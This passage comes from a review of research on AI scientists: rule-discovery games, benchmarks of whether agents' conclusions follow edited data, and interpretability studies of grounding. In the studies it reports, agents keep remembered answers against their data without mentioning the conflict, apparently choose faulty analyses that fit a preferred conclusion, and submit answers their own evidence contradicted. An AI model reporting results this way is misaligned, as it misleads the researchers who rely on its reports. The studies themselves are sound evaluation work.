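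Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared consistency with medical errors. They used patient descriptions paired with mistakes that language models had made and physicians had confirmed. More self-consistent models tended to repeat more of these mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for ordinary benchmark scores. They call this a dilemma, because developers want a model to use the same concepts when it does its work and when it reviews it.

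Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will write a bad haiku, check it carefully and approve it. A stable interpretation is worth having only if something outside it can show when it is wrong. A research agent therefore gains little by asking itself whether it has used "marks" correctly, unless it also looks at cases that could prove it wrong.

### Finding a rule by experiment

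In *Playing ZendoWorld*, players create many such cases themselves. They look for a hidden rule about colored blocks, wedges and pyramids, as in Odeen, but the pieces stand in realistic three-dimensional scenes and can touch, point at or lie on top of one another. The player starts with one scene that follows the rule and one that doesn't, then builds a new scene and predicts whether it follows the rule. If the prediction is right, the player may guess the rule. If the guess is wrong, the game shows a scene that refutes it. The player loses if it has not found the rule after about thirty scenes.

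The researchers compared four kinds of agent on 28 rules, with five games per rule:

- The plain agent shows a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) all the scenes so far and asks it for a new scene or a rule. Nothing makes it check the rule against the scenes.
- The Bayesian agent keeps up to 25 possible rules in English. A language model translates each into code, and the agent runs the code on the scenes, drops rules that do badly and asks for better versions.
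- The concept-learning agent asks a vision-language model what kinds of objects, properties and relations appear in the first scenes. It adds those words to a general language for writing rules and searches for a rule that fits.
- The "oracle" uses a rule language that people wrote for this game and a vision network trained on its scenes. It searches the language for rules that fit.

The first three agents need a general-purpose model, and the table gives their results with GPT-5.6 Terra at low reasoning effort. The text descriptions list each piece and its properties, so the agent doesn't have to recognize anything.

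| Player | Games won, from images | Games won, from text descriptions | Correct predictions about its own scenes, from images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 33.6% | 58.6% | 36.2% |
| Bayesian agent | 27.1% | 22.9% | 79.6% |
| Concept-learning agent | 35.7% | 54.3% | 62.2% |
| Oracle | 92.1% | 96.4% | 70.8% |
| People (six of the 28 rules) | 73.3% | not tested | 53.9% |

The plain agent gained 25 percentage points when it read descriptions of the scenes instead of looking at them, so many of its failures came from misreading the images. The images were computer-generated, which may have contributed, since models learn mostly from ordinary photographs. But models also misread symbols in other settings. In *Cognitive Mismatch in Multimodal Large Language Models for Discrete Symbol Understanding*, Li, Kuang and colleagues (2026) found that models often recited a law of physics correctly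 and then misread the graph or circuit it applied to. When shown malformed Chinese characters, models often replaced them with the nearest real character and so missed the error they were supposed to find. A scientist who did this with data would miss the observations that don't fit expectations.

Even with text descriptions, the plain agent lost about four games in ten. It won 35 of 45 games with the simplest rules, such as "at least 3 blue pieces". With rules about odd and even numbers or about which kind of piece is more common, it won 27 of 45. With rules that involve spatial relations or combine conditions, it won 18 of 45.

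The plain agent seems to have had particular trouble with the word "flat". Six of the 28 rules contain it, and the agent lost all 30 games with those rules, including the games with "exactly 3 flat pieces", a rule in the simplest class. It won 82 of the other 110. The counts don't show why. "Flat" may cover several positions that the descriptions name separately. If so, the agent would have had to group them itself before it could state the rule, which would be a small version of what a scientist does when introducing a term. The concept-learning agent, which builds its own vocabulary, found "exactly 3 flat pieces" in two of five games with Terra and in all ten games with two smaller models.

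People did better than the language-model agents on the six rules that both groups attempted. The human sample was small, with 19 volunteers from the researchers' own institution and ten games per rule, and individual win rates varied widely. The comparison also understates what current models can do, because low effort limits how much a model can reason before it answers, and more capable models than Terra came out later in 2026. The plain agent had the further disadvantage that it could not run code to test a rule. Norelli's criteria require an AI scientist to check its explanations with its interpreter, and this agent submitted its rules without doing so. A failure under those conditions does not show that the model could not have interpreted the rules if something had prompted it to.

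### Predicting labels and choosing experiments

The Bayesian agent did check its rules and made the most accurate predictions, but it won the fewest games. *Playing ZendoWorld* concludes that labeling scenes correctly and recovering the rule are different abilities. That is plausible, and people showed the opposite pattern, winning most of their games while predicting only slightly better than chance.

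But these predictions are a poor measure of understanding because the players built the scenes themselves. A good experiment is one whose result the player cannot predict. A player who keeps building familiar kinds of scenes will be right nearly every time and learn nothing. In the games with text descriptions, 26% of the scenes that the Bayesian agent with Terra proposed were exact copies of earlier ones. The plain agent's 36.2% is also weaker evidence against it than it seems, because a game ends when the player finds the rule, so most predictions come from players who are still working with a wrong one.

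The researchers measured more directly how informative each experiment was. They listed up to twenty of the most probable rules that still fitted the evidence and measured how evenly the new scene divided them. If rules with half of the total probability predict that the scene will follow the hidden rule and the others predict that it won't, the result provides one bit of information. If all the rules give the same prediction, it provides none. The oracle's scenes averaged 0.54 bits, randomly generated scenes 0.39, the concept-learning agent's scenes 0.25, and the Bayesian and plain agents' scenes less than 0.2.

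Three agents built on a capable language model chose worse experiments than a random generator. The measure judges every agent by the rules in the oracle's language, so it could miss the value of a scene that settled a question only the agent was asking. But the many repeated scenes suggest that this limitation isn't the whole explanation.

Poor experiments may not be the main reason these agents lost. When the researchers made the oracle build its scenes at random, it still won 134 of 140 games from text descriptions, compared with 135 when it chose them carefully. With the right language to search, almost any varied set of scenes was enough. The Bayesian agent could test rules but rarely came up with the right one. It won 27 of 45 games with the simplest rules and only 5 of the other 95. Its initial guesses came from asking the model for rules about color, shape and similar features that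 would fit one scene, and a single scene gives little reason to think of a rule about an odd number of pieces. In Odeen, too, failures usually began with the network that proposed explanations, not the one that interpreted them.

### A rule outside the fixed language

The oracle's record is the best argument in ZendoWorld for a fixed interpreter, but the oracle never found the rule "same number of blue pieces and red pieces". The researchers had deliberately left the phrase "same amount" out of its language. With text descriptions, the oracle lost all five games with this rule, as did the version that experimented at random. The plain agent with Terra won two of five, and the concept-learning agent won 19 of 20 across all four models.

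This is close to the situation Norelli warns about, in which a new phenomenon does not fit the terms that people have built in. The oracle had every other advantage over the other agents, but it lacked the terms to describe what it observed. The plain agent writes its rules in English, so it had the words it needed.

The oracle could still have described the scenes without the missing phrase if its grammar allows numbers up to three, as other rules in the game suggest. The grammar includes "exactly", "zero", "and" and "or", and no scene has more than seven pieces, so the oracle could have said that each scene has zero blue and zero red pieces, or exactly one of each, or exactly two of each, or exactly three of each. This description joins eight simple rules, and an agent that tries simpler rules first is unlikely to reach it during a game. A definition could have given the oracle a shorter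 way to say this, as "zem" did in the universe of four objects, if the oracle had been able to add definitions to its language.

The concept-learning agent's success does not clearly favor learned interpreters either. People wrote the general rule language that it searches, and that language could evidently express the comparison. The agent learned only the words for pieces, properties and relations, and relied on a vision-language model to decide when they applied. It also looks for new words only in the first five scenes, when it has little evidence about which distinctions the hidden rule depends on.

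## Tests of whether research agents' conclusions follow their data

A ZendoWorld player who finds the hidden rule has almost certainly learned it from the scenes, because nobody has published that rule. Research agents, however, often work on questions whose answers they have already read. An agent that answers correctly may have analyzed the data or remembered a paper, and Zhang and Li argue that nobody can be sure which from that run alone.

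### Why one correct run is not enough

Two agents could receive the same file of gene activity data, use the same code to compute the average activity of each candidate gene, print the same numbers and answer PECAM1. One of them would have answered PAX7 if the numbers had favored it, while the other would have answered PECAM1 whatever the numbers were. A grader who sees only this run can't tell the agents apart and has to give them the same score.

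This argument shows that a single run can't prove an agent used its data, but the run can still be evidence that it did. An agent that computes the right difference and cites it in its answer has probably used it. The argument also applies to any finite number of runs, since two agents could agree on three files and differ on a fourth. Still, each changed file rules out some of the ways an agent could be right without using the data.

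Zhang and Li therefore also tested each agent on shuffled files that left the evidence intact and on files with the evidence withdrawn or reversed. Before running the agents, they registered a statistic for each question, such as the difference in averages for a marker gene, and they recomputed it on every edited file to confirm that the edit had worked. They also had to remove accidental clues, such as an old file name in a compressed file's header that revealed a swap to one agent during development.

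The questions came from BAISBench, a benchmark based on published studies of single cells. Of the 193 questions in its discovery section, a single statistic could settle only 22, and the data did not support the official answer to four of those. That left 18, so the results apply to fairly simple questions with a known answer and a clear calculation.

### Evidence-grounded accuracy

Let *E* be the original file, *W* the file with the evidence withdrawn and *R* the file with the evidence reversed. Write *a*(*E*) for the agent's answer on *E*, *k* for the official answer and *k*′ for the option that the reversed data support. In slightly simplified notation, Zhang and Li define evidence-grounded accuracy as the probability that all three of these conditions hold:

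1. *a*(*E*) = *k*
2. *a*(*W*) ≠ *a*(*E*), or the agent states that *W* does not support an answer
3. *a*(*R*) = *k*′

In the PECAM1 question, for example, the agents had to choose between PECAM1 and three other genes. Each agent made one to three runs on every version of the file.

| Agent and number of runs | Original file | PECAM1 deleted | PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped | All conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
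| Claude Haiku 4.5 (3) | PECAM1 | PECAM1, but states that the data do not support an answer | PAX7 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (2) | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PAX7 | No |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (1), Claude Opus 5.5 (3), Claude Sonnet 5 (3), GPT-5.6 Sol (3), Biomni (1) | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | No |

Ordinary accuracy on this question is 16 out of 16, but evidence-grounded accuracy is 3 out of 16. The Opus run that noticed the gene was missing but named it anyway fails the second condition because it reported partial support for its answer.

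The Haiku runs also named the missing gene, but they pass because they added that the data could not support an answer. The two Terra runs in the second row followed the swap just as well and fail only because they did not say this. The other three options are well-known markers of other cells, so an agent could reasonably reach PECAM1 by ruling them out. When evidence is withdrawn, passing therefore depends partly on candor about the data, which matters in a scientific report but is different from analyzing the data correctly.

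### Results on eighteen questions

| Agent | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni, running on Sonnet 5 | 100% | not tested | 67% | 39% |

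Excluding Biomni, a separate biomedical agent, the three Claude models averaged 95% accuracy with the data and 83% with only the question and some background. Their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%. Random variation between runs does not explain the gap, because shuffling the file changed their answers no more often than rerunning the same file.

Haiku was the least accurate model but had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy. It may have had less knowledge to recall, but part of its lead came from runs in which it changed its answer after the deletion without reporting that anything was missing. Under a stricter version of the measure, which requires the agent to report that something is missing, all six agents scored between 17% and 28%. Eighteen questions are too few to rank the models with confidence. For example, the 95% interval for how often Opus followed reversed evidence is 39%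 to 80%.

The format of the questions explains many of the failures on withdrawn evidence. Logicians distinguish revising a belief from contraction, which means giving one up without adopting its opposite. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) applies this distinction to language models. An agent that must choose one of four answers cannot contract. When Zhang and Li added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer", the Claude models chose it in 57% of the runs with withdrawn evidence and never on the original data. The benchmark credit they received for repeating the official answer after a withdrawal fell from 77% to 31%. The new option helped much less on reversed evidence, as it should, because those files did support an answer.

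The benchmark's ordinary scoring does not reward agents for following reversed data, because it compares every answer with the original key. A language model that graded whole runs against the same key also tended to favor runs that ignored the reversal. After Zhang and Li told it that matching the key was not enough, it favored the data-following runs about four times in five.

### What happened when the gene names were hidden

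An agent might ignore reversed evidence because it cannot do the analysis, or because it already has an answer that the analysis does not change. To distinguish these explanations, Zhang and Li took ten questions about genes and replaced every gene name in the data, questions and answer options with a code such as G21386.

| Claude models, ten gene questions | Real names | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without data | 87% | 27% |
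| Correct with data | 94% | 91% |
| Followed reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

When codes replaced the familiar names, the models had almost nothing to recall, but they analyzed the data almost as accurately as before. They also followed the reversed evidence in nearly every run. So the models had been able to do the analysis all along, but what they remembered about the familiar names had interfered with their use of the results.

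Another comparison fits this explanation less well. Across all eighteen questions, agents followed reversed evidence in 62% of the runs where they could answer correctly without data, and in 57% of the others. If remembered answers were the whole problem, the first figure should be clearly lower. The questions differ in other ways that may hide the effect. The experiment with codes is a better test because it changes only the names. But an agent can also tell from a name what kind of gene it is looking at, and Zhang and Li acknowledge that removing those cues may have contributed to the result.

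Hiding the names solved only part of the problem. When a coded gene was missing from the file, agents often checked the other three, found that none fitted and chose the missing one, which required no knowledge of biology.

### When it is reasonable to distrust the data

Prior knowledge is often better evidence than one data file. Suppose a biologist thinks the odds are 10,000 to 1 that PECAM1, not PAX7, marks endothelial cells, and that one file in a thousand contains a mix-up that would make PAX7 look like the marker. A file that favors PAX7 is then about a thousand times more likely if PAX7 is the marker than if PECAM1 is. By Bayes' rule, the biologist should divide the odds for PECAM1 by a thousand, which leaves them at 10 to 1, so she should still answer PECAM1. If a second, independent file showed the same thing, the odds would become 100 to 1 in favor of PAX7.

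Zhang and Li's measure counts an agent as failing if it keeps the expected answer after the data are changed, even when it is right to distrust the data. In one test, they changed a dataset so that RHO, a gene normally active in the eye's rod cells, appeared active in cone cells instead. Sonnet found the gene most active in cones, but it wrote that "the RHO column looks mis-annotated" and answered rods "from known biology, not from the RHO data". Its diagnosis was correct, since Zhang and Li had altered the column. They reply that agents are suspicious only of evidence that contradicts the expected answer. Most of the runs that kept that answer also never mentioned a conflict, so a reader of the report would not learn that the data supported a different one.

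Research agents can also overreact to data. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) warns that an AI scientist with poor rules for updating its beliefs may respond too strongly to noisy anomalies or drop a valid hypothesis too early. The opposite risk, dismissing valid data, is greatest where the established view is wrong. Bisht and colleagues suspect that a statistical model would have rejected Shechtman's diffraction pattern because it disagreed with everything in the training text.

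Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, measured both the benefit and the cost of familiar names. They gave five language models rows of numbers from 20 scientific datasets and asked them to predict a further value. With only five example rows, correct variable names raised the median *R*², a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect, by 0.34. With a hundred rows the gain was only 0.04. Attaching the names to the wrong columns removed most of the benefit. (Ma and colleagues call the match between names and values "semantic grounding", which is neither symbol grounding nor evidence grounding.)

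The researchers then tested whether the models' predictions followed the variables' names or the numbers. A beam's depth affects how far it bends much more than its width does. In one task, every example beam had equal depth and width, so it was impossible to tell from the numbers which mattered more. The models' predictions followed the names, and swapping the names reversed them. When the researchers added examples that contradicted the names, four of the five models shifted toward the examples about as a Bayesian would. But they differed greatly in how much weight they gave the names. With five examples, all contradicting the names, the share of the prediction that came from the names ranged from 0.04 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 0.81 for Gemini 3 Flash. A scientist with only a few surprising observations would therefore get quite different advice from these two models.

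An agent's prior can reasonably change how much weight it gives to a result, but the agent should not change its analysis to suit a conclusion. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, found signs that some agents do this. Yang gave four agents the same synthetic health records and asked whether an exposure, alcohol in some runs and a COVID-19 vaccine in others, caused throat cancer. The exposure did cause cancer in these records, but an agent could hide much of the effect by adjusting for doctor's visits and medication that came after the exposure. Claude Opus 4.8 chose this faulty adjustment for its final answer in 6% of the alcohol runs and 66% of the vaccine runs.

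Yang made a second dataset to check whether the agents thought that later medication really did play a different role for vaccines. In this dataset the exposure was harmless, and the same faulty adjustment made it look harmful. GLM-5.2 had used the adjustment more often for the vaccine in the first dataset (72% against 40%), but in the second it used it in 20% of the alcohol runs and none of the vaccine runs. A preference for the expected result would produce this reversal, but a belief about the role of medication would not. Yang calls the evidence suggestive, and not every agent showed the pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose the faulty adjustment in either dataset, even though its evidence-grounded accuracy in Zhang and Li's test was only 33%. This may be because Yang asked for an estimate from unfamiliar records, while Zhang and Li asked a multiple-choice question with a well-known answer.

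Clearer instructions also helped. GLM-5.2 found the vaccine harmful in 12% of the original runs, and in 46% once Yang had specified the effect he wanted estimated and pointed out which measurements came after the exposure. *Epistemic Blinding* (2026) proposes the more general precaution of replacing names with codes before the analysis, as in a blinded clinical trial. This is meant to reveal the influence of prior knowledge, not suppress it. If the answer changes when the real names are replaced, the researcher at least knows that the data alone did not determine the conclusion.

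### What agents do with evidence during an investigation

Multiple-choice questions show little about how an agent handles evidence over a long investigation. For *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight domains, from simulating molecules to identifying unknown ions in a solution. They used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B.

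The researchers then analyzed 626 traces, the written records of what an agent thought, did and observed. A language model labeled the steps in each trace, for example as a hypothesis, a test or a piece of evidence, and drew arrows between connected steps. An arrow ran from a measurement to the agent's interpretation of it, so if a measurement had no such arrow, the agent had apparently ignored it.

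By this method, agents ignored evidence in 68% of the traces and never updated a hypothesis in 71%. They replaced a hypothesis in response to contrary evidence in 26% of the traces. In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 requested a list of molecules with a given formula and received twenty, including the right one. It then guessed structures one by one without using the list. In another trace, the molecule it proposed should have produced a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the experiment showed three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but later submitted that molecule as its answer, reasoning that simulations can be wrong.

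The 68% is the share of traces in which the agent left at least one result unused, not the share of results left unused. An agent that runs more tests therefore has more chances to leave one unused. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the most tool calls and performed best, yet it left evidence unused in 81% of its traces, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS-120B. It also revised hypotheses after contrary evidence in 41% of traces, compared with 13% for GPT-OSS-120B.

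The 26% also can't be read as the share of refutations that agents acted on, because an agent whose first hypothesis is correct has nothing to revise. A more direct sign of failure is a contradiction that the agent neither resolves nor answers with an alternative. Ríos-García and colleagues found such contradictions in 23% of the traces from Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24% from GPT-4o and 8% from GPT-OSS-120B. These rates are still a serious problem for a scientist, but a smaller one than the headline figures suggest.

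The labeling may also have exaggerated the neglect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models under study, did the labeling. It was told to leave out an arrow when in doubt, and a missing arrow counts as ignored evidence. Three experts checked the labels on 25 traces and agreed with 95.7% of them, but an expert reviewing existing arrows may not notice a missing one. An agent can also use a result without writing that it did. Zhang and Li's method avoids this last problem because it compares answers and does not depend on what the agent wrote.

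GPT-4o is from 2024 and the other two models are from 2025, so the exact rates are probably out of date. The newer models tested by Zhang and Li and by Yang still often failed to follow their data, though those experiments measured different things.

Ríos-García and colleagues also asked whether better software around the model would help. A model's reasoning ability, measured with separate questions, accounted for 41.4% of the variation in success that their statistical model explained, while the choice between two scaffolds (the programs that prompt the model and run its tools) accounted for 1.5%. They conclude that better scaffolding alone cannot fix the problem. But both scaffolds were simple, and neither required the agent to track its hypotheses.

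### Systems that record their hypotheses

Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, built a scaffold that requires an agent to link its conclusions to evidence. Under their Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, the agent enters each hypothesis in a register with a probability that it is true. The agent may change that probability only by attaching a piece of evidence and certifying that the result is sound, and the register keeps every change. The agent may declare a hypothesis supported only if its probability is 0.8 or above, and refuted only if it is 0.2 or below.

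The protocol was tested with GPT-5.5 on questions about which crystal structures a fixed computer model of atomic forces prefers, and why. In one run, the agent assigned a probability of 0.50 to a textbook explanation based on electron states, which fell to 0.14 after testing. It then proposed a refined version with a probability of 0.58, which fell to 0.18. After that, it looked elsewhere and found an exception that became part of its final rule.

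An agent with the same model and computational tools but no register devoted 83% of the relevant steps to tests and none to updating beliefs. The comparison somewhat favors the protocol, because the agent with the register had a tool for recording beliefs, while the other would have had to write them in prose unprompted. Each agent also had only three runs, and Takahara and Mizoguchi did not show that the agent with the register reached more accurate conclusions.

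The agent also chooses the probabilities and certifies its own evidence, so it could still favor the answer it expects. No hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 was overturned. The agent may have been confident only when it should have been, or it may not have tested its favored hypotheses hard enough. The register alone can't show which, but an independent check of the evidence might.

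*EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence that explicit hypotheses improve results. The system writes each hypothesis as a structural causal model, a graph of what affects what with equations for the effects. It keeps several rival models and looks for an experiment for which they predict different results. It records each model's prediction before the experiment. If a prediction fails, the system changes part of the model and discards any revision that no longer fits the earlier results. *EvoBelief* (2026) takes a similar approach with predictive claims, each with the conditions under which it applies, and revises them in response to counterexamples.

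In one simulated world, EvoSCM first hypothesized a force that declined in proportion to distance. This model predicted too strong a force at intermediate distances, so the system added a term that weakened it there. A later change corrected the errors at short range and led to the true law. Across a set of these worlds, EvoSCM raised GPT-5.5's average score for explaining the hidden physics from 51.6% to 75.1%. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the system's causal models with hypotheses in ordinary prose, the score fell to 48.2%, below that of the unaided agent. The score fell by about as much when the system chose its experiments at random.

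These causal models also count as explanations in Norelli's sense, because a different reader can use them to predict new cases. Qwen3.6, a weaker language model, scored 30.7% alone and 74.0% with causal models that GPT-5.6 Sol had developed, and its prediction error fell from 0.19 to about 0.0001. People fixed the general form of the causal models, but the system can add a hidden variable when the existing variables do not account for the data, much as the agent in the tendon example introduced factor K.

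However, the worlds in this test had unfamiliar laws, so the agent had little to remember. Zhao and colleagues tested the system only in simulations, and nobody has shown that it would follow the data when a famous gene name suggests another answer. Zhang and Li's edited files would be a good test of this.

### Why following data is not symbol grounding

Evidence-grounded accuracy rose from 39% to 69% when codes replaced the gene names, which suggests that it does not measure symbol grounding. If it did, hiding the names should have lowered it. On some theories of reference, biologists' long use of the name "PECAM1" is enough to connect even a language model's use of it to the gene, whereas the code G21386 has no connection to anything outside the experiment.

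Knowing what a name stands for can even cause a low score, as with the pathologist who answers "PECAM1" without opening the file. Sonnet distrusted the RHO column because it associated the name with rod cells.

The experiment with codes does provide evidence about words that Zhang and Li left in place, such as "marker" and "expressed". The agents could not rely on a familiar gene name, so they had to work out which comparison of the data these words required. They followed that comparison in 93% of the runs with reversed evidence. In Norelli's terms, they had a working interpreter for these words, at least for fairly simple questions. With the real names restored, they had the same interpreter and data, but in about four out of ten runs they gave an answer that the interpreter would have rejected.

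## Evidence from inside the networks

When Zhang and Li tested whether their agents could apply the word "marker" to data, they had only the agents' answers. Answers don't show how an agent reached them. Researchers who have access to a network's weights can also look inside it for whatever connects a word to the thing it stands for.

### Reading out a quantity and changing it

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them from layer to layer until the last layer produces an output. Suppose a researcher suspects that a network keeps track of temperature. The usual way to find out has three steps:

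1. Record the activations for many inputs whose temperature the researcher knows, and train a small separate program, called a probe, to predict the temperature from the activations.
2. Repeat this with an untrained copy of the network. Even random weights preserve some information about the input, so the probe should do clearly better on the trained network.
3. Change the activations until the probe reports a different temperature, and check whether the network's output changes as it should.

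Without the third step, the temperature might be readable from the activations but play no part in the output.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) took all three steps with Othello-GPT, a small language model that continues lists of Othello moves. Norelli's OLIVAW started with the rules of the game, but Othello-GPT received only sequences of 60 different tokens, with nothing to indicate that they named squares on a board. After it was trained on 20 million random games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time.

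The probe classified each square as black, white or empty. It misclassified 1.7% of the squares at the best layer of the trained network and 26% at the same layer of an untrained one. Li and colleagues then changed the network's activations so that the probe's output showed one altered square, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors per position on average, compared with 2.68 when the activations were left unchanged. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models and found that they all learned the layout of the board.

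A probe's label can still be misleading. Li and colleagues needed a small neural network as their probe, because a simpler, linear one got at least 20% of the squares wrong. Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that a linear probe works if it is trained to detect whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. Li and colleagues had labeled the discs "black" and "white", but the network apparently represents them as "mine" and "yours".

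### Connecting a word with its surroundings

Othello-GPT has no words for the discs it tracks. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied how a network comes to connect a word with what it describes. They trained small networks from scratch on transcripts of conversations with young children, which include notes on what is happening, such as a child taking a book from her mother.

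Wu and colleagues gave each word two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech. To the network, "book" in a note and "book" in speech were as different as "book" and "horse", so it had to learn any connection between them. In the test, a note says that a child asked for a new book, and the child says "I love this", followed by a blank. The researchers measured the surprisal of the spoken word "book", which is −log *P*, where *P* is the probability the network gives to that word. They then replaced "book" in the note with another noun, such as "toy", and measured it again. The grounding information gain for a word *v* is

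*G*(*v*) = average of [surprisal of *v* after a note about something else − surprisal of *v* after a note about *v*].

A positive *G* means the matching note makes the spoken word easier to predict. The average covers ten contexts for each of 100 nouns, with the other 99 nouns as replacements.

The gain grew during training in Transformers, the design behind most language models, and in Mamba-2, a newer alternative. It hardly grew in LSTMs, an older design that compresses all earlier text into a running summary and cannot look up an earlier item by its content. Early in training, the gain was largest for words whose two tokens often occurred close together. Later, the gain kept growing, but how often the tokens occurred close together explained less and less of it, so the networks were not just memorizing which tokens go together.

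The researchers traced the effect to attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that carry information from earlier positions to the current one. In some heads, which they call aggregate heads, much of this information goes from "book" in the note to the position just before the spoken "book". These heads are mostly in the seventh and eighth of twelve layers. Switching them off raised the surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62, roughly halving the probability of the right word. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads barely changed it, to 4.76.

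In this experiment, however, the "environment" is more text. The network learned to translate one vocabulary into another, and it could presumably have done the same if the notes had been in French. Harnad's dictionary also connects words to other words without grounding any of them. Wu and colleagues accept that the experiment can be seen as a study of symbol binding, meaning how symbols connect with one another.

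Their second experiment is a better answer to this objection. They replaced the notes with photographs, which the network received through an image encoder that had never been trained on text. For the mismatched cases, they used an image generator to paint over the object. The matching photograph again made the word easier to predict, though the effect was smaller. Switching off the aggregate heads raised the surprisal from 7.69 to 8.40, while switching off random heads raised it to 7.87. Nobody had described these scenes to the network in words, so it had learned a connection between how things look and what people call them.

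The connection was weak. Even with the object in view, the network typically gave the right word a probability of about 1 in 2,000 (a surprisal of 7.69, using natural logarithms). The researchers also found heads with the same pattern in LLaVA-1.5, a full-sized vision-language model, but did not systematically test whether the model depends on them.

### Structure shared by images and text

Norelli wanted a connection between images and text that people could inspect. He objects that CLIP's interpreter is formed through countless small changes to its weights during training, which obscures how it was created. His alternative, ASIF, uses 1.6 million captioned images to link a network trained only on images with one trained only on text, without changing either network.

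To judge whether a caption fits a new photograph, ASIF compares the photograph with all the images in the collection and the caption with all the captions. Each comparison produces a list of 1.6 million similarities, and only the largest count. If the two lists agree, the caption fits. For example, a photograph of a dog on a beach will resemble the collection's pictures of dogs near water. The caption "a dog by the sea" will resemble the captions of those same pictures, while "a tax form" will resemble the captions of different ones. Norelli describes ASIF's performance as comparable to CLIP's, with no further training.

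ASIF is also easy to revise, which Norelli requires of an AI scientist's interpreter. Adding a few diffraction patterns captioned "quasicrystal" would extend it to that word within seconds, and anyone can trace a wrong classification to the captioned images behind it. But somebody has to supply the captions, and ASIF gives the system no way to decide what revisions it needs.

The method works only because similar images tend to have similar captions. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the much broader Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks grow, they converge on the same representation of reality, whether they learn from text, images or sound. If correct, this would weaken Bender and Koller's argument about the octopus, because a network that had only read about coconuts would arrange its concepts much like one that had seen pictures of them.

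Their evidence came from 1,024 captioned images. For each one, they measured how much its ten nearest neighbors in an image network overlapped with its ten nearest neighbors in a text network. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement with larger collections. The overlap fell from 13.5% with 1,024 images to 0.8% with 15 million, while pairs of image networks, or of text networks, still had overlaps of 35% to 62%. In a small collection, a car's nearest neighbor in both networks may be the only other car. In a large one, its nearest neighbor may be a car in the same pose in the image network, and a caption that mentions the same model in the text network. The overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbors grew with the collection.

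They conclude that image and text networks share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Some of their measurements don't fit this conclusion neatly. They compared how two networks rank the distances between pairs of images. Over the whole collection, image and text networks reached only 51–58% of the agreement between two image networks, but among images of the same class they reached 77–85%. If the networks disagreed mainly about fine detail, the percentage should be lower within a class than over the whole collection.

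Other results from 2026 also disagree about how far the convergence goes:

- Koepke and colleagues found that recent language models no longer match image networks better as they improve on reasoning tests. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the trend continues if the captions are clean and informative, though agreement remains far below that between networks of the same kind.
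- Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, argue that the mismatch comes from the data, so larger networks won't remove it. They also show that vision-language models fail more often when their image and text representations match poorly.
- *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that separately trained networks learn the same representation, up to a rotation, under certain conditions. The two media must depict the same world, and training must pair up inputs that show the same state of it. Predicting the next word turns out to be an inefficient way to get there. A text encoder trained with paired inputs matched image networks better than language models 660 times its size.

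Even a perfect match between networks would not show what they represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem, which philosophers often explain with a state that responds to horses and also to cows on dark nights. The state could represent horses and sometimes be wrong, or it could represent "horse or cow on a dark night" and always be right. Two networks that both respond this way will match perfectly whichever description is correct. Similarly, two networks could agree exactly on which tendon samples show the pattern attributed to factor K, even if neither could distinguish the hormone's effect from the freezer's.

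### Predicting orbits without gravity

A network can also predict observations very well without representing the quantity a scientist would use to explain them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a Transformer on planetary orbits in ten million simulated solar systems. The model predicted new positions almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.9999.

The researchers then trained the model further to predict the force on each planet, giving it a small share of the true values. If it had learned Newtonian mechanics from the orbits, a few examples should have been enough, because force depends in a simple way on the masses and the distance, but its predictions were poor. They also searched for a formula that described the predicted strength of the force in each of five samples of solar systems and found a different one for each, including *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)),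 which doesn't include distance. The same search recovered Newton's law when the predictions came from a method that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

Vafa and colleagues tested Othello models in a similar way. When they retrained models to draw the board, the models often got it wrong but still got the legal moves right, because different boards can allow the same moves. They conclude that the models recover only "enough of" the board to tell which moves are legal. But earlier training on Othello moves still helped with other tasks, such as judging which player had more discs, where it raised a Transformer's accuracy from 75% to 96%.

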